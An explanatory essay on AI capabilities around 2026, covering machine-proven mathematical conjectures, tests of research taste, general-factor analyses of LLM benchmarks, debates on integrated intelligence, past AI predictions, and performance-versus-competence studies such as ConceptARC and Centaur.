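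*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's October release solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, each solved problem would have cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. A system that solved problems mainly by trying huge numbers of cases would probably have cost far more and found a larger share of counterexamples. But the model failed on more than nine problems in ten, so its insight was unreliable.

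A problem about colouring the plane shows the difference between search and insight more directly. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model later showed that five aren't enough either. It proved that if any five-colouring existed, a better-behaved one would too, and then that no such well-behaved colouring is possible. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings before, but Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, considers this use of them new. He had assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger arrangement. As with the dominoes, the solution came instead from a different description of the problem.

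The strangest idea so far may be in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz worked towards proving it for much of her career. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) the day after the release, she complained that the paper was horribly written and described its central construction as "completely new" and "alien craziness". That was a first impression, and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed. But a construction that baffles a leading specialist is hard to describe as a rearrangement of familiar parts.

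Other successes owed more to what people had overlooked. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, using a fairly straightforward method that nobody had tried. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who thinks mathematicians had probably held themselves back by believing the conjecture. She said they would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent studying the model's.

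Experts also misjudged matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The time needed to multiply two n × n tables grows roughly as n^ω, and the school method gives ω = 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the best possible value was 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, which for n = 10,000 means about ten times as many steps as they expected. Kahneman and Klein's work gave reason to doubt their confidence, because mathematicians get daily feedback on their sense of which step to try next, but for more than fifty years they had none on their guesses about ω.

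In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Riemann result is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They are right that 17 million lines of code have not yet given anyone much understanding, but readers' lack of understanding doesn't show that the system had no ideas. Blanc and colleagues published their explanation of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof one day after PSI announced it, so at least some machine proofs contain ideas that people can understand. An unreadable proof could contain good ideas too, just as a mathematician can have good ideas and explain them badly.

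### Choosing the next step

Mathematicians chose all of these problems and made them famous before a machine solved them. Whether a machine could choose problems as well depends on its research taste. Anthropic tested a small part of this using records of 129 working sessions from early 2026. In each session, a researcher using Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour that led nowhere useful. Anthropic showed various models the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

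These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because every session in the study contains a human mistake. Suppose a researcher chooses a good next step 90% of the time and a model 64% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well at 64% of them and seem better, even though the researcher is better overall. A model as good as the researcher could also get this score, if the situations that mislead people tend to mislead models as well. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like.

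Seen this way, the earlier score of 51% is quite poor. In nearly half the cases, Opus 4.5 couldn't improve on a step that had sent the session off course.

The judging may have favoured the models too. The judge saw how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had carried out the model's step, so any problems it would have run into never appeared. A Claude judge might also rate suggestions like its own more highly. A fairer test would pick moments at random, carry out both suggestions from the same starting point, and have someone compare the results without knowing which came from the model's suggestion.

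The comparison between models is more useful, since they all faced the same moments. With a sample of 129, a rise of 13 points is about twice the standard error, so it probably reflects a real improvement. Anthropic suggests that models may learn research taste as they learned to explain jokes, after doing it badly for a while. It also allows that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher.

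Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that the answer will differ between small choices and large ones. A researcher who tries the wrong fix for a crashing program usually finds out within hours, and a company that records such sessions can train models on thousands of these choices and their outcomes. Feedback on the choice of a field or a conjecture is much slower. Aaronson and Ambainis waited about 17 years to learn that their conjecture was true, and no scientist lives long enough to learn from many such choices. Models will have little feedback of this kind to learn from, but scientists have also had very little from which to develop their taste in big problems.

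## Integrated intelligence: one general ability or a collection of skills

AI models proved famous conjectures in 2026, but METR's staff found nothing useful in the evaluations that models designed for them. A person with such an uneven record would seem very odd, because we expect someone brilliant at one kind of thinking to be at least competent at most others. Some critics conclude that machines have a collection of separate skills rather than the single integrated intelligence that people have.

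"Integrated" has no settled definition, and people who use the word may mean any of three things:

| Meaning | Example in a person | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated abilities | People with large vocabularies tend to be good at puzzles too | A score on one test helps to predict scores on others |
| A joined-up system | A cook smells burning, remembers the toast, feels alarmed and runs to the kitchen | Information that reaches one part is available to the rest |
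| A single point of view | Someone keeps a promise she made last year | Aims and beliefs stay consistent over time, or the system notices that they have changed |

A machine could have one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Calculating a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests of different human abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this overlap.

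Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 LLMs that had taken 12 tests. Three of those tests make a small worked example:

| | Word problems | Mathematical knowledge | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |

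Suppose one factor is the only reason these scores correlate. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are a, b and c, then ab = 0.80, ac = 0.67 and bc = 0.78. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

a² = 0.80 × 0.67 / 0.78 = 0.69,

so a is 0.83. In the same way, b is 0.97 and c is 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test that the factor accounts for. The average of the three squares is 0.76, so the factor accounts for 76% of the variation in these tests.

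Three tests nearly always fit a single factor, so a fourth is needed as a check. Here the fourth is Winogrande, which asks a model to complete sentences. For example, if John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, which of the two is small? Winogrande's correlation with US history is 0.89, and US history's loading on the factor is 0.81, so Winogrande's loading would have to be 0.89/0.81, or 1.10. A loading is a correlation and can't be greater than 1, so the two tests must have something in common besides the factor. It may be reading, because the history questions come with long passages.

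The full set of 12 tests gave a similar result. Every correlation was positive, with an average of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. If integration means correlated abilities, these LLMs were more integrated than people are.

Other researchers have found a dominant factor too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks. The share is about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI also found that models' rankings agree almost as well across different kinds of benchmark (a median correlation of 0.68) as within one kind (0.79). But the number of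 factors depends partly on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### What the factor means in models and in people

Part of the difference between 66% and 40–50% comes from the tests. Human tests are short because people get tired, so luck affects the scores, whereas the median LLM test had 300 questions. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests also covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability.

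A sample of models also differs from a sample of people because developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones. A sample that covers several years therefore mixes weak early models with strong later ones, which can make scores on different tests correlate. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary if we tested toddlers, schoolchildren and adults together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the factor but not most of it.

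What remains could still have several causes. Models learn from much the same text, and developers try to do well on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all.

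A little evidence supports the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the data separated Claude models from the rest, though it was only borderline significant. In 2024 and 2025, Claude models were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that Anthropic's work on one kind of task didn't fully carry over to others. Krakauer also found that the general factor's share fell from 92% to 77% between two periods in 2023 and 2024, as developers began to specialise, but he had only seven models for each period.

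The same uncertainty applies to people. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 abilities, half of what each one measures, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. This is close to the correlation found in real human test scores. Another theory is that abilities help one another to develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

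Supporters of a single underlying ability can reply that the general factor changes very little from one set of tests to another. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from different sets correlated above 0.95. But Thomson's theory also predicts this, because a long enough set of tests would draw on nearly all the small abilities.

A general factor describes how individuals differ, not what happens inside any of them. The people who played brain-training games for six weeks got better at the games but not at other mental tests, even though their abilities presumably correlated across the group, as they do in other groups. So a general factor is not evidence of a unified mind, either in LLMs or in humans.

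### A brain with specialised parts

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has spent much of her career showing that language and reasoning use different parts of the brain. She finds each volunteer's language areas by comparing the brain's responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words. In 2011 she and her colleagues reported that these areas hardly responded when the same people did arithmetic, remembered locations or listened to music.

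Brain damage can separate the two abilities. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe damage to their language areas. They had trouble telling a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man, but they could work out both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Fedorenko and colleagues studied 80 people with brain injuries. Damage to a network active during many kinds of difficult task predicted how much reasoning ability a patient had lost, while damage to the language areas did not.

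That network gives human thought a general component, since the same regions help with many problems. But it works alongside specialised regions, so a mind can have separate parts and still be integrated. The parts share information very quickly. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald played the sound "ba" over a film of a mouth saying "ga", and most adults heard "da" because their brains had combined sight and sound before they were aware of either.

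Even a person's single point of view is less unified than it feels. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient, P.S., after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled speech and a snowy scene to the other half. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half hadn't seen the snow, so it invented a reason for the shovel.

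Researchers disagree about how divided such patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, whichever hand they answered with. Still, P.S. showed no sign of doubt when he gave his explanation, and some of the unity that healthy people feel may be made up in a similar way.

LLMs have specialised parts too, so specialisation is a poor way to tell a machine from a brain. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied Fedorenko's comparison of sentences and nonsense to 18 LLMs. In each, they found units that responded mainly to language, and switching those units off harmed language tasks much more than switching off random ones. They found similar groups of units for reasoning in some models but not others.

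### Ten abilities scored separately

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a tenth of the total score, rather than relying on a general factor.

| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
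| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is a jagged profile, with very high scores on some abilities and low ones on others that people find easy. The zero for storage stands out, since the tests included recalling the name of somebody met the day before and the plot of a film from the previous weekend. Developers worked around this by giving models very long context windows. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and they thought it would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

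The total depends heavily on how much each ability counts. GPT-5 would get 91% if knowledge, reading and mathematics made up 90% of the score, but 32% if storing memories made up half. The total also depends on which abilities are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the framework leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the human theory, including touch and smell.

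An average can also hide a complete failure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the geometric mean is only 1.9, even after replacing the zero with a tiny number to keep the whole result from being zero.

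Such a severe penalty makes sense for an engine, which won't run without fuel however good its pistons are, but it gives strange results for people. A deaf person would score close to zero overall. So would the amnesiac Henry Molaison, who scored 112 on an IQ test less than two years after his operation. His case shows that a mind can lose the ability to store memories and keep most of its other abilities, though the loss was serious enough that he could never again live on his own.

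Later results, on different tests, suggest how the profile has changed. The three points GPT-5 lost for reasoning were for finding hidden rules and adapting to feedback. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, which requires both, using a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero for reasoning about images, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. Perception, memory and action have to work together in that task, because the system must read the screen, keep its goal in mind and click in the right place.

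Progress on memory is less clear. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and reported little evidence that they learned from experience. Much stronger models came out that autumn, so the result may already be out of date. Methods that add new facts to a model's weights with little forgetting exist on a small scale, so the gap looks temporary.

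### Strange intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also takes human abilities as the standard, and proposes testing AI systems on each important one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this standard is misleading. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
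2. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.
3. So we can't rank all intelligent systems on a single scale without making arbitrary choices.
4. A system built very differently from us will have different strengths and blind spots.
5. So a bizarre error reveals a blind spot, but doesn't by itself show that the system lacks general intelligence.

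Premise 2 fits the ten-ability score, which ranged from 32% to 91% depending on the weights. The general factor doesn't contradict step 3, because this single number predicts a good deal about an LLM only among similar systems on similar tests. It can't be used to decide how much weight a dolphin's echolocation should get relative to a person's algebra.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image network that labels a strawberry as a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people are unintelligent. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against the common criticism that these errors prove a network has learned nothing about the objects it names. They altered photographs in ways people could hardly see, so that a network would label a dog as a cat, for example. Then they trained a new network on the altered photographs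 with the wrong labels. The new network correctly identified many unaltered photographs, so the changes that fooled the first one must have contained real information about cats that people don't notice.

The words "by itself" matter in the conclusion because if every failure counted as mere strangeness, no evidence could ever show that a system lacked general intelligence. Premise 1 rules this out, since a system that fails across a wide range of tasks is by definition less general. A fair test would therefore choose tasks at random from a stated range and count the failures. A single absurd answer found after a long search shows only that the system has a blind spot.

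The argument also limits what we can conclude from a machine's success at one task. A model that proves a theorem might be unable to run a shop. In people, a high IQ score goes with other abilities, so an employer can reasonably infer some of those abilities from the score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing the same inference about a machine.

Strange errors are a practical problem even if they don't count against a system's intelligence. We know roughly when a tired colleague is likely to make a mistake, so we know when to check their work. It is much harder to know where to check when a system handles the difficult parts perfectly and then gets something obvious wrong.

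### Six required components

Subasioglu and Subasioglu, in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, reject the idea that performance is enough. They argue that a definition based on results doesn't tell engineers what to build, and that "true intelligence" needs six components drawn from human psychology and the brain:

- senses that work together in a body, or in a sufficiently advanced virtual world
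- core directives, such as self-preservation, that give rise to curiosity and other motives
- a network of concepts that changes with each experience
- specialised modules with close connections between them
- an orchestration layer, like the brain's prefrontal cortex, that coordinates the modules and monitors the system's own thinking
- "interconnectedness", an unmeasurable quality that they think produces consciousness.

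A system's level, from one to five, is how many of the first five components it has. This is the fullest account here of integration as a connected system, and it also requires the system to have its own drives.

The proposal is useful as a list of things to try. Self-monitoring is a good example because a system that detects when it is likely to be wrong can request help instead of making up a medical diagnosis. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also cite evidence that the prefrontal cortex's connections to the rest of the brain predict how intelligent a person is.

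However, the fact that human intelligence has these components doesn't mean that all intelligence needs them. The framework even requires each component to be a distinct part of the system, so a single network that monitored its own errors perfectly would not qualify. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that what a system is made of doesn't matter.

Counting components also gives some odd rankings. A driverless car might reach level two, because it combines cameras, lasers and radar and its programmed purpose could count as a core directive, while an LLM that proves theorems might not reach level one.

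The paper's examples of what machines can't do are already out of date. One is that an AI without a body can't truly grasp why a big empty box may take less effort to pick up than a little block of lead. Current LLMs explain this easily. The claim could still be true if "truly" grasping something requires more than explaining it correctly, but then it no longer predicts any failure. The sixth component, interconnectedness, has the same problem, since Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that a system with the other five would be equivalent for practical purposes. Interconnectedness may matter a great deal for consciousness, but it wouldn't change what the system could do.

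### Where one mind ends

The weights of an LLM don't have a single point of view in any ordinary sense. Thousands of copies can run at once, each conversation with its own context, so one copy has no access to another's conversation. If anything has a lasting point of view, it must be a larger system that includes a memory.

Krakauer thinks we should always assess the larger system. In his view, testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person while "forbidding them to write anything down". Human brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years, and most of what people have achieved since then depends on writing, mathematics and institutions.

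The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

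An agent's folder of notes can meet all these conditions. If Otto and his notebook are one mind, a model and its notes are at least a candidate for being one too. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that looking things up in a store is no substitute for an integrated memory. A person who learns that a colleague is unreliable will read that colleague's next email differently without looking anything up. An agent will do so only if its harness loads the right note at the right time. This difference is real, but it shrinks as retrieval improves.

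Researchers can measure whether such an agent keeps a consistent point of view. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing whether an agent remembers information over long interactions, keeps its objectives when conditions change and revises its beliefs consistently. An agent could pass all of these tests without having chosen its objectives.

Teams of agents are harder to classify. Suppose a lead agent starts 200 copies of a model to rebuild a large program, and one copy finds a faulty piece of code. The others will keep using it until a message reaches them. The copies share only what they write down for each other, whereas the halves of a human brain exchange signals many times a second through about 200 million nerve fibres.

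One way to decide whether a system is a single mind is to ask what happens when two of its parts hold opposite beliefs. If I believe that a shop is open and also that it is closed, I have contradicted myself and need to change my mind. If one colleague believes it is open and another believes it is closed, they disagree, and each may have good reasons. Copies of a model with separate contexts can disagree in the same way, even though their weights are identical. A team of these copies is more like a group of colleagues than a single mind, but it can still achieve things that no copy could manage alone.

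## What it shows when a machine matches human performance

AI systems have closed many gaps that critics once called permanent, and people draw two conclusions from this. One is that the remaining gaps will close too, because predictions that machines would never do something have so often been wrong. The other is that a machine that performs as well as a person must think in the same way.

### A record of predictions

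Alan Turing observed in 1950 that people who claimed machines could never do something were usually generalising from experience. They had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. Optimists now generalise in the opposite direction, from the failures of such claims, but a fair record has to include the optimists' own predictions too.

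*How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes the 1967 forecast below, and *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes the one by LeCun and Browning.

| Year | Prediction or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | It took 40 |
| 1965 | Simon: within 20 years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | False in 1985 |
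| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus: no chess program can play even amateur chess | A program beat him in 1967 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky: the problem of AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by the late 1990s |
| 1972 | Dreyfus: programs that follow explicit rules won't acquire everyday common sense | Has held |
| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will be able to beat everyone | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
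| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist: it may take 100 years for a computer to beat people at Go | It took 19 |
| 2004 | Frank Levy and Richard Murnane: it is hard to imagine finding the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic | Google was testing driverless cars in traffic by 2010 |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: AI will do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021 |
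| 2022 | Yann LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Text-trained chatbots explained this correctly by 2023 |
| 2022 | LeCun and Jacob Browning: a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Unsettled |
| 2022 | Gary Marcus: in 2029 AI will still not be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Holding in 2026 |

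The table can't show how often such predictions fail, because it lists famous ones, and some are famous because they failed. A claim that machines will never do something can also be settled only by a machine doing it. Any list of settled "never" claims will therefore consist entirely of failures, even if most such claims are true.

Forecasts with a date and a number avoid this. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt published professional forecasters' predictions of the best AI scores in June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on exam questions from many subjects (forecast 57.1%, actual 67.5%) and, slightly, on recognising actions in videos. But they overestimated progress on image networks' resistance to deliberately misleading pictures (forecast 70.4%, actual 66.6%).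 Four questions are a small sample, but they were chosen before the results were known.

The sceptics' worst predictions were mostly about games and text, where a machine can practise easily or learn from an enormous record, while the optimists' worst were about whole jobs. A network that reads scans well doesn't replace a radiologist, who also talks to doctors, handles unusual cases and takes responsibility for the result. The history therefore gives more reason to expect progress in mathematics than in cooking.

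The sceptics were sometimes right about the method they had in mind. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and stored millions of hand-written facts, never acquired everyday common sense. Dreyfus's claim about rule-following programs has lasted because he limited it to a specific class of systems. Levy and Murnane, however, were wrong about rules too. In a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, driverless cars turned left across moving traffic, relying largely on right-of-way rules that engineers had written.

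Vague wording makes other predictions hard to score. Minsky didn't say what "substantially solved" meant, and LeCun and Browning didn't say how close a system must come to "approximate" human intelligence. Their claim about training on text alone may never be tested directly, since the leading models now also train on images and by trial and error. Dreyfus's remark about chess described the programs of 1965, but people often cite it as a failed prediction about what machines would never do.

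Both sides also change their standards. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as a test of common sense. Programs scored about 90% by 2019, and two of the test's creators later concluded, with others, that a model could pass without much common sense.

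Revising a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. People learned from chess programs that a machine could win by searching, just as they learned from aeroplanes that flight doesn't require flapping. Revision becomes an evasion when critics change the test after every success and never say what would persuade them. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they treat a test score as proof of the ability the test is named after. Melanie Mitchell warns against this in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

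### Clever Hans

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Someone can perform better or worse than their competence would suggest. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months didn't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they didn't know hidden objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that many of these babies did know, but forgot the toy or couldn't coordinate the search.

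The best-known case of performance without competence is Clever Hans, a horse who in the early 1900s answered arithmetic questions, told the time and identified composers by tapping his hoof. A commission in 1904 found no trickery, and Hans could answer even when his trainer was absent. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own expression even when he tried.

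Hans's answers had been correct, so asking him more questions in the same way would not have shown whether he was counting or reading people's faces. Pfungst instead found a situation in which the two abilities would lead to different behavior.

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should work more like this. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she takes six principles from research on babies and animals:

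- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey's "smile" is a sign of terror.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations.
- Vary the test in ways that shouldn't matter.
- Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
- Consider whether performance and competence differ.
- Study the failures, and publish negative results.

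Her example of the second principle is a series of studies of babies that spanned 17 years. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that babies chose whichever scene had the bouncing. The original team challenged that experiment in 2015. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI models rarely get this much scrutiny before newer ones replace them.

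### The right answer by the wrong rule

Mitchell's group applied the principles to ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like Chollet's but simpler, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve 480 puzzles and state the rule they had found for each. People had done the same in an earlier study. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

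In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as digits that each stood for a colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the colour's digit, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but it relied on digits the designers had meant to be arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

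| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | About 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |

OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than people but used the intended idea less reliably. The reported share of people's correct answers that relied on an unintended idea is probably a little low, because about 19% of the rules behind their correct answers were missing or unclear. Excluding those answers, the share would be about 9%.

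When the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of digits, the models' scores understated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini's descriptions matched the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles, but only 5.8% of its grids were correct, partly because some were the wrong size.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since people saw colours and the models mostly saw digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", leaving the puzzles logically identical. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second, so the model had been relying partly on familiar notation.

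People rely on familiar settings too. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann tested five Brazilian children who sold goods in street markets. The children got 98% of sums right while selling, but only 37% when given similar sums as bare arithmetic. The result shows that their skill was tied to the market, though few people would conclude that they couldn't really add.

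### Tests from late 2026

A person who has understood a rule can usually do several things with it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, therefore tested five uses of each rule in 400 public ARC puzzles. The model had to:

1. write a program that carries out the rule
2. judge which of five new examples follow it
3. invent an example
4. repair a faulty example
5. work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

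Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer in the ordinary way, 63.4%, but passed all five tests on about the same share, 38.6%. On 50 new puzzles, none of the five models passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Some of this drop occurs simply because there are more tests to pass. A solver that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. The researchers allowed for this in a small experiment with GPT-5.4, using 20 puzzles on which it had already passed every test. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, only slightly more than the 20.2% for testing one use five times.

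Beger and colleagues also report that models often gave answers that contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. These contradictions add little to the fact that the answers were wrong, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. Each test also ran in a new context window, so the model couldn't consult the program it had written. A student who knows the rule for long division but makes a slip contradicts herself in the same sense. The contradictions do show that most of the errors didn't come from consistently applying a mistaken rule.

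The study has no human scores for the five uses. The designers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague solved it in the ordinary way, which is little evidence of how often people could also invent, repair and reverse the examples. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones have since come out. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to win.

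Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency in a simpler way. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and gave models ten grids to solve for each one. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. This gap would not show up in a benchmark with one test grid per puzzle. Still, the model got 63% of all the grids right, and if those successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles, not 23%. It seems to have learned some rules fully and many others only in part.

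The researchers also compared the model's internal states for different puzzles. These tended to be more alike if the puzzles involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the scenes and rules were very different. In the middle layers, the state for one puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same operation than to that for a puzzle with a different one in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to about 72%. The model had therefore formed some general ideas, though Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that it uses them to find its answers.

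### Predicting people without explaining them

Some models match people's choices, including their mistakes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in August 2025, introduced Centaur, an LLM trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen, with an accuracy of up to 64% according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* After the further training, its internal states also resembled human brain activity more closely. The researchers presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

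In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) applied controls like Pfungst's to the four tasks where Centaur did best. In one task, people learn which trees grow in which garden and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding compared Centaur with specialised psychological models that had the full information.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
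|---|---|
| The record of the experiment, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The same record, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

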